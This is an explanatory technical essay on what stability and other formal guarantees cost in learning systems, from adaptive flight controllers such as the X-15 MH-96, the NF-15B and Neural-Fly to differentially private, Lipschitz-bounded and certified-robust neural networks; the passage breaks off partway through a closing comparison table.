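Removing one part of a certified design gives the most direct measurement of how much the guarantee increases error. Patil's drift-window law, which learns from estimated accelerations, keeps the gain at or above 0.5 in every direction, and the guaranteed rate of convergence is proportional to this limit. Removing the limit reduced the error on the 25-weight network after 60 seconds by about 35%, from 0.013 to 0.0082. But the smallest gain fell to 0.005 and was still falling, so the guaranteed rate had dropped a hundredfold and no longer had a lower limit. Whether this matters depends on how long the system has to keep learning, because with a gain near zero it would respond slowly if the plant changed.

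Violating other requirements of the proof had little effect in the same tests. The theorem requires a learning gain above 0.5, but lower gains only slowed learning and did not cause instability. The proof also requires a projection adapted to the gain matrix. When the allowed set was small, an ordinary projection violated the required inequality in 1.9% of updates, but accuracy did not change.

The leak could reduce accuracy more. On the 25-weight network, leak values above 0.001 increased both the weight error and the error in the learned dynamics. The benchmark theorem requires a value above 0.03, although for a different law and different networks. Patil did not run the benchmark with a leak that large, so the accuracy of a fully certified version is unknown and could well be much worse than the published results.

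Loose constants are part of the reason, because the conditions on the gains combine several worst-case estimates like the one that was twelve times too large. Tighter estimates of the network's derivatives along the actual path might therefore make certification less restrictive without a new learning rule.

Loose bounds can still guide a design. According to the proof for the adjoint-window law, long windows should worsen performance because small errors grow exponentially during the simulation. This growth should become important at about 0.7 seconds, based on the plant's measured sensitivity. In the tests, the error was lowest with a window of 0.4 seconds and almost quadrupled as the window increased from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds.

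The largest test was a simulated swimmer with six links and a network of 356 weights. After 60 seconds, every method, including NODE-CL and Adam, predicted the swimmer's motion worse than the untrained network did. The gain matrix for 356 weights needs only about half a megabyte, so memory for it was not the obstacle. Patil had cut the number of stored segments to 30 and the updates to ten per second, so more data or computation might have helped. The benchmark therefore contains no successful run with more than 162 weights.

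## Results on aircraft, drones and robots

Patil's benchmarks ran in simulation. Engineers have been flying adaptive controllers since the late 1950s, at first without stability proofs.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, at up to Mach 6.7. Only the third aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive autopilot, Honeywell's MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct how it worked. The autopilot compared the measured rate of rotation with a desired rate and sent the difference, multiplied by an adjustable gain, to the control surfaces. A high gain makes an aircraft follow commands closely, but too high a gain makes it oscillate. The MH-96 kept the gain as high as it could. It monitored its output at around 0.5 Hz, where engineers expected instability to appear first. If the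 signal there passed a fixed threshold, the autopilot lowered the gain, and otherwise it raised it.

This rule was not based on a Lyapunov function, but it worked well for years. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as high as or higher than the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline of the flight of 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing in the thin air and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. After three turns it came out in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle (a self-sustaining oscillation) that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up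 17 seconds after that, and the pilot, Michael Adams, died.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that switching off the autopilot would probably have prevented it. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. The gain rule made this likely after a high-altitude flight. Control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so no oscillation appears and the gain rises. NASA (2015) reports that its reviewers used describing-function analysis, an old approximate method, to explain the oscillation, and that one of them thought designers relying only on simulation might have missed it.

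The autopilot was one of several causes of the accident. The electrical fault came first, and ground controllers kept telling Adams that he was in good shape while they had evidence of malfunctions. Even so, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

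Dydek and colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. With the reconstructed MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun into a dive, much as the real one had. With a controller designed from a stability proof, it completed the manoeuvre. This controller's update law has a leak that switches on only when the weights exceed a limit, and it excludes the part of the error that comes from control surfaces reaching their stops.

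Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but one simulated failure is far too little evidence for that. They assumed the 80% loss, and their simulation did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. The new controller also used more measurements of the aircraft's state and included a fixed controller tuned at ten points along the planned path. They report no run with the fixed controller alone, so it is unclear how much the adaptation contributed.

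Engineers still use the idea of adjusting a single gain. NASA's Space Launch System rocket has a fixed controller whose overall gain rises when the tracking error is excessive and falls when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested the control software on an F/A-18 fighter over more than 100 simulated launch trajectories.

### A proof in the cockpit

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which flew on a modified F-15 from 2006, did have a proof. A fixed controller used a simple model of the aircraft to compute commands, and a neural network added corrections. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, give its update law:

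$$\dot W=-G\,\bigl(ZB+L|Z|W\bigr).$$

$B$ is the list of inputs, $Z$ is a learning signal computed from the tracking error, $G$ is the adaptation gain and $L$ sets the strength of the leak. This is e-modification. The engineers had removed the products of inputs from the network to keep it small, so its output was a weighted sum and the classical kind of proof applied. They also added limits on the weights and a dead zone set at 120% of the errors they saw on a healthy aircraft. A Lyapunov proof guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded.

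In the main test, the flight computer froze one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft. Pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. The average rating for precise tracking worsened from 4 without adaptation to 5 with it.

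That average comes from two pilots' ratings, 3 and 7, so it is weak evidence of the controller's overall quality. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes trace the 7 to a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it rocking. A weight that fed roll motion into the pitch command had grown too large. In their model, changing another weight from $-0.15$ to $-0.5$ returned the roll response to normal. That weight did not change in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

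The proof correctly bounded the tracking error, which stayed small, but the aircraft was unpleasant to fly. The proof did not model the pilot, who is also part of the feedback loop. Pilots also learn, and one pilot's rating of the frozen stabilator improved from 5 on the first attempt without adaptation to 3 on a later date, as large an improvement as any the network achieved.

Burken and colleagues identified another flaw. One of the network's inputs was the output of the fixed feedback controller, which is computed from the same error as the learning signal. The two usually had the same sign, so their product kept pushing the weight in one direction, much as $x^2$ did in the scalar drift example. A delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer worsened the problem. Every pilot command produced an error that no weight could remove, so the weight grew until the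 aircraft oscillated, and the oscillation made the weight grow faster.

The redesigned version dropped this input, used one dead zone per axis, reduced the gain during large manoeuvres and added weight decay. The average rating improved to 3. In rolls from one bank angle to another, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 to 7 degrees per second. Because the engineers made all the changes together, the flights do not show which ones mattered.

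The original network did better when the problem was instability. Engineers could make the F-15 less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the nose, responded to the aircraft's angle in the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which is how much extra lag a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. At the most severe setting flown with adaptation, the network raised the margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees. The increase in degrees somewhat overstates the benefit, because adaptation also made the loop faster, and the same delay adds more phase lag in a faster loop. The delay the loop could tolerate rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds. At the mildest setting, the margin was already 47 degrees and the network barely changed it.

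However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test that swept the stick through a range of frequencies, and one reached its limit. The aircraft matched its reference model better afterwards, but its stability margin at high frequencies had shrunk. The update law did not measure that margin, so the learning would have responded only once oscillations had begun.

### Simpler laws on the F/A-18

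NASA's next programme tried much simpler controllers, partly because they would be easier to verify. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared three of them with a fixed controller on an F/A-18 in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*. The simplest used a plain Lyapunov-type law to adjust essentially one weight for pitch and one for roll. The second normalised the gain and added a damping term to the law. The most complex also learned a constant correction on each axis.

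The engineers simulated an 80% loss of pitch damping and, separately, a change in roll damping large enough to reverse its sign. After these failures, all three adaptive controllers made it easier for pilots to bring the nose onto a target or move into position, but helped much less with holding the position precisely. On the healthy aircraft, the two simpler controllers did no noticeable harm, but the most complex one kept changing how the aircraft responded to the stick during abrupt manoeuvres. The pilot rated the most complex controller 5 for target acquisition, a task for which the fixed controller was satisfactory.

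The worst event occurred with the intermediate controller, while the aircraft was flying close behind another without its roll damping. The controller's roll weight had reached exactly the value needed to cancel the failure. Then the other aircraft's wake pushed steadily on one wing, which left a constant bias in the roll error. Whenever the aircraft rolled in the matching direction, the update law changed the weight as if the bias came from incorrect damping. Within a few seconds the weight had the same size but the opposite sign, which doubled the effect of the failure, and a severe oscillation began.

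Hanson and colleagues had added the extra terms because the simplest law adapted too much in simulation and became unstable. In flight, however, the simplest law had no significant side effects, while the law with the extra terms produced the oscillation. They suggest filtering constant biases out of the roll law's input, as the pitch law already did.

Tracking error was again a poor guide to handling. After the loss of pitch damping, the intermediate controller brought one pilot's tracking error back to its level in the healthy aircraft, but the pilot rated the handling worse, at 5 compared with 2.

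Guided bombs are a more natural use for adaptive control because they have no pilot to interact with the learning, and their flights are so short that a slowly drifting weight has little time to do damage. Boeing engineers added adaptive control to the autopilot of JDAM, a kit that turns unguided bombs into guided ones, so that an autopilot designed for one version could handle versions with different shapes. Sharma and Lavretsky reported flight tests of such an autopilot in 2006.

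### L1 adaptive control

A high adaptation gain makes a controller learn quickly but usually leaves it more vulnerable to delays. L1 adaptive control is meant to remove this trade-off. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) describes it as offering guaranteed robustness and fast adaptation. The method is named after the L1 norm, which is used in its performance bounds.

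The scalar plant $\dot x=\theta^*x+u$ with $\theta^*=2$ shows how it works. Let the command be $u=-3x+v$, where $-3x$ is fixed feedback and $v$ is the part that learning will influence. The controller runs a prediction $\hat x$ of the plant's state alongside the real plant and learns from the difference:

$$\dot{\hat x}=-3\hat x+v+\hat\theta x,\qquad \dot{\hat\theta}=-\gamma x(\hat x-x).$$

The usual Lyapunov argument, applied to the prediction error, gives $|\hat x-x|\le 2/\sqrt\gamma$ if the prediction starts at the true state and $\hat\theta$ starts at zero. With a gain of 10,000 the prediction is never off by more than 0.02. The estimate then passes through a low-pass filter of bandwidth $\omega$, which keeps its rapid changes out of the command. With a reference signal $r$,

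$$\dot v=\omega\,(r-\hat\theta x-v).$$

Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control*, argue that the learning in such a controller is superfluous. The algebra supports them here. The prediction equation says that $v+\hat\theta x$ equals $\dot{\hat x}+3\hat x$. Substituting this into the filter and integrating gives

$$v=-\omega\hat x+\omega\int(r-3\hat x)\,dt+\text{constant}.$$

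The learned weight $\hat\theta$ no longer appears, which leaves a proportional-integral (PI) controller acting on a prediction that is within 0.02 of the measured state. If the designer removed the learning and used the measured state directly, the loop would be stable whenever $\omega>\theta^*-3$. The designer therefore needs an upper bound on $\theta^*$ and a fast enough filter, but not an estimate of $\theta^*$.

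Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, analysed a simple plant with a measurable state and found that adding the filter to a standard adaptive controller worsened both its performance and its robustness.

Hovakimyan's group rejects both papers. A University of Illinois page warns that they will mislead readers and links to detailed rebuttals. In the university's *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the group argues that the design separates adaptation from robustness and lets engineers predict performance, then improve it by adapting faster and widening the filter's bandwidth.

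In the scalar example both descriptions are accurate. The filter sets the robustness, as the proponents intended, so the guarantee does not depend on what the controller has learned. The group itself supported this view by showing that, for output-feedback versions, the idealised controller has the structure of a disturbance observer, a fixed filter that estimates disturbances and subtracts them.

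In flight tests that used the Rohrs counterexample as a benchmark, the L1 controller remained stable and predictable on a small unmanned aircraft. Showing that the adaptation was responsible would require flying the equivalent fixed controller under the same conditions.

### Neural-Fly

Neural-Fly, which O'Connell, Shi and colleagues at Caltech published in 2022, divides the work between gradient descent and a stability proof. It estimates the force of the wind on a drone as

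$$f\approx\phi(x)\,a ,$$

where $\phi$ is a deep network that takes the drone's state as input and $a$ is a short list of weights describing the current wind. The researchers trained $\phi$ by gradient descent on about 12 minutes of flight data from several wind speeds. During training, a second network tried to identify the wind speed from the features, and $\phi$ learned to make this impossible. The features therefore had to capture what different winds have in common, leaving the differences to $a$.

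In flight $\phi$ is frozen and only $a$ changes:

$$\dot{\hat a}=-\lambda\hat a-P\phi^\top R^{-1}(\phi\hat a-y)+P\phi^\top s .$$

The first term is a leak. The second corrects the error in predicting $y$, the force inferred from the drone's measured motion, and the third responds to the tracking error $s$. $P$ is a gain matrix, which is practical to use because $a$ is so short, and $R$ reflects how noisy the measurement is. Control engineers call a law that uses both errors "composite". Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, in *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, describe testing such a law on a small-scale NASA transport aircraft, which they flew with and without the adaptation.

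Freezing the features keeps the output linear in the weights that change in flight, so the classical proof applies without a Taylor remainder. By the theorem, the tracking error shrinks exponentially into a region whose size depends on the measurement noise, how fast the wind changes and how well the features fit. Poor features enlarge this region but don't make the loop unstable, as long as the misfit stays bounded. Nobody can know the misfit in advance for a wind outside the training data, so the theorem gives a qualitative assurance more than a usable numerical bound.

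The team flew a drone using Neural-Fly in a figure eight in a wind tunnel. Its RMS error was about 3 centimetres in still air and 9 in a wind of 12 metres per second, roughly double the strongest wind in the training data. A conventional nonlinear controller had errors of about 12 and 24 centimetres. Neural-Fly also beat an L1 controller and incremental dynamic inversion, a non-learning method that infers disturbances from recent acceleration measurements, though its lead over incremental inversion was much smaller than over the conventional controller. This is better evidence than the adaptive transformer's outdoor flight because the team flew several strong baselines on the same path.

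A 2025 successor by He, Choudhary and Shi adapts every layer of the pre-trained network in flight and again includes a stability analysis. They report errors 19% to 39% lower than those of several adaptive baselines on a real quadcopter in changing wind. Starting from a trained network should also keep the Taylor remainder small.

### Controllers trained only for performance

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues took the opposite approach with Swift, a racing drone they described in 2023. They trained a small network in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher reward, given here mainly for progress toward the next gate. They used data from real flights to correct the simulator, then froze the network. Swift raced three human champions, won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest lap time. It had no stability proof, and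 several of its ten defeats involved a collision with a gate or the opponent. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi with a network that commanded the motors directly.

A classical guarantee would be hard even to state for drone racing. An adaptive-control proof usually assumes a given reference trajectory, measured states and actuators whose effects the designer at least partly knows. A racing drone has to find its own path through the gates, and Swift estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors. An engineer could supply a trajectory and prove that the drone follows it, but the proof would not show whether the trajectory was good. Walking robots add another difficulty because their feet make and break contact with the ground, which abruptly changes the effect of a motor command.

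In 2023, Song, Romero and colleagues tested how much the reference trajectory matters by racing a network trained by reinforcement learning against optimal controllers, which plan a path and then track it. The network was faster. They attributed this to its ability to optimise progress through the gates directly, while the optimal controllers had to stay on their planned path even when the real drone deviated from the model. The optimal controllers were not adaptive, but they depend on a reference trajectory as adaptive controllers do.

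Huang and colleagues ran a closer comparison the same year on a task that suits adaptive control. A small drone had to follow a given path in unsteady wind. Their system, DATT, used a network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, which received a wind estimate from an L1-type estimator during flight. DATT tracked more accurately than an adaptive nonlinear controller and an adaptive controller that plans ahead, including on paths with corners too sharp for any drone to follow exactly. Its network also used less than a quarter of the planning controller's computing time.

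This is good evidence that training for performance can give better accuracy even when a reference trajectory is available. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because average errors over a limited number of flights are a poor guide to rare failures, such as the crash of the X-15-3 after 64 earlier flights.

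## What guarantees cost in training large networks

As of 5 December 2026, no published large language model appears to have learned with an update law derived from a Lyapunov function. The adaptive transformer that flew on a drone, with about 40,000 weights, is among the largest networks that have.

The nearest candidates start from ordinary optimisers. *LyAm* (2025) treats the loss as a Lyapunov function and rescales Adam's learning rate to make the loss fall steadily. The paper claims convergence to global or near-global minima under reasonable assumptions, but a falling loss alone does not guarantee this. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trains language models with a method related to the projection operator. After a gradient step, its optimiser limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input, then pulls the weights back into a neighbourhood of their starting values. This bounds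 the weights but does not guarantee anything about the text the model writes.

Developers of large models mostly choose optimisers based on their results. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) covers optimisers from AdamW to memory-efficient and matrix-based methods, and *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that some newer methods outperform AdamW although their theory is incomplete. A Lyapunov-derived law would also solve a problem that language-model training doesn't have, which is that a controller cannot measure its network's own error. Language-model training can measure this error because the correct next word is in the data.

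Some training procedures do start from a different kind of proof. Researchers have measured the drawbacks of relying on three of these proofs in networks far larger than those used in flight controllers.

### Differential privacy

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, including personal information. Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Let $\mathcal A$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, $D$ and $D'$ two datasets that differ in one example, and $O$ any set of possible trained models. The procedure is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

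$$\Pr[\mathcal A(D)\in O]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal A(D')\in O]+\delta$$

for every choice of $D$, $D'$ and $O$. Here $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure.

With $\epsilon=2$, one example can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. If $\delta$ is ignored, someone who starts with even odds that a certain passage was in the training data can become at most about 88% sure of it from what they learn from the model.

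The usual way to guarantee differential privacy is differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch, shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, averages all the gradients, and adds random noise. An optimiser such as Adam then uses the noisy average (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*).

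In a model with two weights, a batch of four examples might have the gradients $(3,4)$, $(0.3,-0.4)$, $(-0.6,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$. Their average is $(0.8,0.9)$, nearly all of it from the first example. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 changes only the first, which becomes $(0.6,0.8)$, and the average falls to $(0.2,0.1)$. With a noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise added to each component of the average has a standard deviation of $0.614/4\approx0.15$. If the noise drawn is $(-0.10,0.18)$, the noisy gradient is $(0.10,0.28)$, and plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights by $(-0.010,-0.028)$.

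Replacing the first example's gradient with zero would change the clipped average by at most 0.25 in length, whatever the example contained, and the noise partly hides a change of that size. Ordinary clipping would not limit one example's influence this way, because it shortens the gradient of the whole batch, and one example can still determine that gradient's direction.

Each update reveals a little about the data, and a program called a privacy accountant adds up the total. Choosing batches at random makes the total much smaller, because an outsider doesn't know which updates used a given example. With a noise multiplier of 0.614 and a $\delta$ of about $10^{-10}$, a single update that was certain to include an example would have an $\epsilon$ of about 11. The training run described below made 100,000 updates with that multiplier and kept the total $\epsilon$ within 2, because each example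 had about one chance in 25,000 of being in any given batch.

The noise is also why private training needs enormous batches. Training adds noise to every weight, so with a clipping limit of 1, a model with a billion weights receives noise with a total length of about $19{,}400/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. With $B=1{,}024$, the noise is about 19 times as long as the longest possible clipped average. With $B=518{,}000$, it is about 0.04 times as long.

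*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) found the same tendency in small language models, where privacy raised the best batch size from 32–64 to 1,024–4,096. The choice of optimiser also mattered less with privacy. At their best batch sizes, the four private optimisers had final losses within 0.25 of each other, whereas Muon and SGD differed by 0.9 without privacy.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, still appears to be the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has 1 billion weights and a guarantee of $\epsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (*VaultGemma*, 2025). Developers have fine-tuned larger models with differential privacy, and *JAX-Privacy* (2026) mentions some at Google with several billion weights, but this protects only the fine-tuning data.

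Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
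| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scored 14 points lower than Gemma 3 on average. The gap was largest on TriviaQA, which depends most on recalling specific facts. On ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma barely beat random guessing, which would score about 25% because most questions have four options. Google describes its performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. This is fair for some benchmarks but slightly generous overall, because GPT-2 did better on three of the six benchmarks the two models have in common and had the higher average.

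Privacy probably accounts for only part of the gap, because Gemma 3 came from a newer training recipe in which it also learned from another model's outputs.

The increase in computation was larger still. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 updates of about 518,000 sequences each, which amounts to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through its data. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion tokens for its 1B model, about a twenty-seventh as many. Ordinary models train efficiently on about 20 tokens per weight, so the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with around 50 billion weights. A developer deciding whether to train privately should probably compare the private model with that larger one, because Gemma 3 1B used far less computation and is too easy a comparison.

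### How private training scales

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models (which learn to fill in missing words) with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise. They then fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of updates and the ratio of noise to batch size. Clipping and noise added little computation, but they changed the best way to use a given amount of it. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model had about $10^8$ weights, compared with about $10^{10}$ without privacy. At privacy budgets between 1 and 10, the best private model usually needed between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per weight.

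In private training, more computation eventually stops reducing the loss. With 10 million training sequences and $\epsilon=4$, the loss stopped improving at about $4\times10^{20}$ operations, and the best model had only 49 million weights. With ten times as many sequences, more than a hundred times as much computation was useful, and the best model had 330 million weights. A developer who wants a larger private model therefore needs more computers and either more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee.

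To get these figures, McKenna and colleagues trained every model with batches of 1,024 and inferred the effect of larger batches from the noise ratio. Their own checks suggest that batch size has some effect beyond that ratio, but when the VaultGemma team used a refined version of the method to plan its training run, the final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

### What the privacy proof leaves open

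The proof covers one sequence at a time. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply one found in many. A secret that someone has posted on twenty websites is therefore not safe. Some documents also appeared in the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. The standard bound for seven copies together multiplies $\epsilon$ by seven, giving 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of more than a million.

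Google also tested directly for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. This is good evidence that the protection works in practice, at least against verbatim copying.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested truthfulness by asking models to write encyclopedia articles and using another model to check each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it had probably never seen the source articles and VaultGemma probably had.

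The same team fine-tuned GPT-J, an ordinary model with 6 billion weights, on recent articles about AI. The share of correct claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy, 33.8% at $\epsilon=16$ and 31.6% at $\epsilon=8$. Fine-tuning at $\epsilon=8$ therefore produced no measurable gain in knowledge of these topics. Standard measures could miss this, because the private models were often better at predicting the articles' text. The accuracy figures come from automatic checking, which is imperfect, but human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

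Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and found that at $\epsilon=13$ it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. But only 580 examples carried facts in each pass. McKenna and colleagues' results suggest that private training works badly on small datasets, so the experiment is probably weak evidence about training on trillions of tokens. It is more relevant to a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its own records. In its *vaultgemma 1b* model card, Google suggests healthcare and finance as uses for the model and warns that it may produce incorrect factual statements.

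### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound $K$ if a change in its input never causes a change more than $K$ times as large in its output:

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\le K\,\|x_1-x_2\| .$$

A small Lipschitz bound $K$ would be useful for a network in a control loop because a small sensor error could then cause only a small error in the command. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers that keep such a bound throughout training.

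Their method acts on each weight matrix after every optimiser step. A matrix stretches inputs by different factors, called its singular values, in different directions, and the largest is the matrix's Lipschitz bound. If the singular values are 2 and 0.5 and the limit is 1, spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by 2, which gives 1 and 0.25. This enforces the limit but also weakens a direction that was already within it, whereas an ideal cap would give 1 and 0.5.

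Computing singular values exactly at every step is slow, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap on them with two polynomials, $x-\alpha x^3$ followed by $x+\alpha x^3$. With $\alpha=0.1$, these reduce a singular value of 2 to 1.37 and leave one of 0.5 almost unchanged. Newhouse and colleagues prove that a suitable $\alpha$ always keeps the matrix within its limit when the optimiser is Muon, because a Muon step has a known maximum size. Adam's steps have no such maximum, so the proof does not cover Adam.

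They also had to change the architecture. Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz bound, so they rescaled it and limited the size of its inputs. They removed the normalisation layers and replaced each shortcut connection with a weighted average. The bound for the whole network then follows from the bounds of its parts. Two consecutive layers that can each double a difference can together quadruple it, so the bound grows very quickly with depth unless every factor is close to 1.

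The main test used transformers with 145 million weights on internet text. Accuracy is how often the model's top choice for the next token was correct.

| Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary transformer) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

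Enforcing a bound of 10 nearly halved the accuracy. The model's average loss was equivalent to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the ordinary transformer. A bound of $10^{264}$ is correct but too loose to be useful in practice, and the model with that bound still had to train on four times as many tokens to match the ordinary transformer.

Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks. It applies to the vectors that represent words, whose size the method limits to 1. Swapping a word for an unrelated one can change its vector by about 1.4, so the bound allows the output scores to change by about 14, easily enough to change the model's answer. The bound is more useful when inputs vary continuously, as pixels and sensor readings do. In a test on small photographs, Newhouse and colleagues trained a network with a bound of 15 to the same 45% accuracy as an ordinary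 one with a bound of 7,619. Attackers had to alter the images more to make the network with the lower bound misclassify them.

The weight limits seem to help keep training stable. The modified transformer trained smoothly with them but diverged without them. The largest signal inside the most accurate constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Signals that small suggest the model's real sensitivity is far below $10^{264}$, but nobody has proved a smaller bound. It is also unknown whether such models would train stably at much larger sizes.

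### Certified training of image classifiers

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Certified training aims to produce a network whose answer provably stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most a radius $r$. The most common method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take and calculates the range of every signal in the network.

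*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for computing the range of outputs from a layer with weight matrix $W$. If the inputs have centre $c$ and half-width $d$, the outputs have centre $Wc$ and half-width $|W|d$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Activation functions such as ReLU never decrease as their input increases, so the algorithm applies them to both ends of each range.

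For example, let two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.15, with $r=0.1$. The first layer computes their sum, $0.65\pm0.2$, and their difference, $0.35\pm0.2$. Both are always positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. Suppose the network's score for the correct class exceeds its score for the wrong class by the sum minus the difference. The interval calculation gives $0.3\pm0.4$ for this margin, which includes negative values, so it cannot certify the answer. But the margin equals twice the second pixel, which is always at least 0.1, so the answer is in fact safe. The calculation fails because it treats the sum and the difference as if they could vary independently.

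Certified training uses gradient descent to reduce the loss computed from the worst scores within these ranges. The network thus learns weights that keep the ranges narrow as well as classify correctly. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one, so an update takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary one. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that keeping the ranges narrow strongly restricts the network, and that wider networks reached higher certified accuracy in every setting tested.

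Guarantees reduce accuracy only slightly on simple images. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main methods under equal conditions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When trained for changes of up to 10% of the brightness range, one method classified 99.2% of the original images correctly, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training, and certified 98.5% of them.

Small colour photographs are much harder. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, ordinary training easily exceeds 90% accuracy. With $r=2/255$, less than 1% of the brightness range, basic interval training reached 67.5% accuracy on the original images and 56.0% certified accuracy. Later methods that relax the worst-case loss do better at this radius. With $r=8/255$, about 3% of the range, one of the stronger methods reached 50.0% and 35.3%. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* had reported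 49.5% and 32.0% at that radius in 2018. Six years of work had therefore raised certified accuracy by only about three points.

Some of the other images may not have been vulnerable. *CTBENCH* also tested networks trained on simulated attacks, without intervals. On MNIST, one of these networks resisted attack on 99.0% of the images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. Certified training gives up accuracy partly to make the network easier to verify.

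### Why these proofs reach larger networks

The table puts the measured costs side by side.

| Method | What the proof covers | Model | Loss of accuracy | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, $\epsilon=2$ | One sequence makes any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely | 1 billion weights | 14 points on average over seven benchmarks | About 27 times as many tokens |
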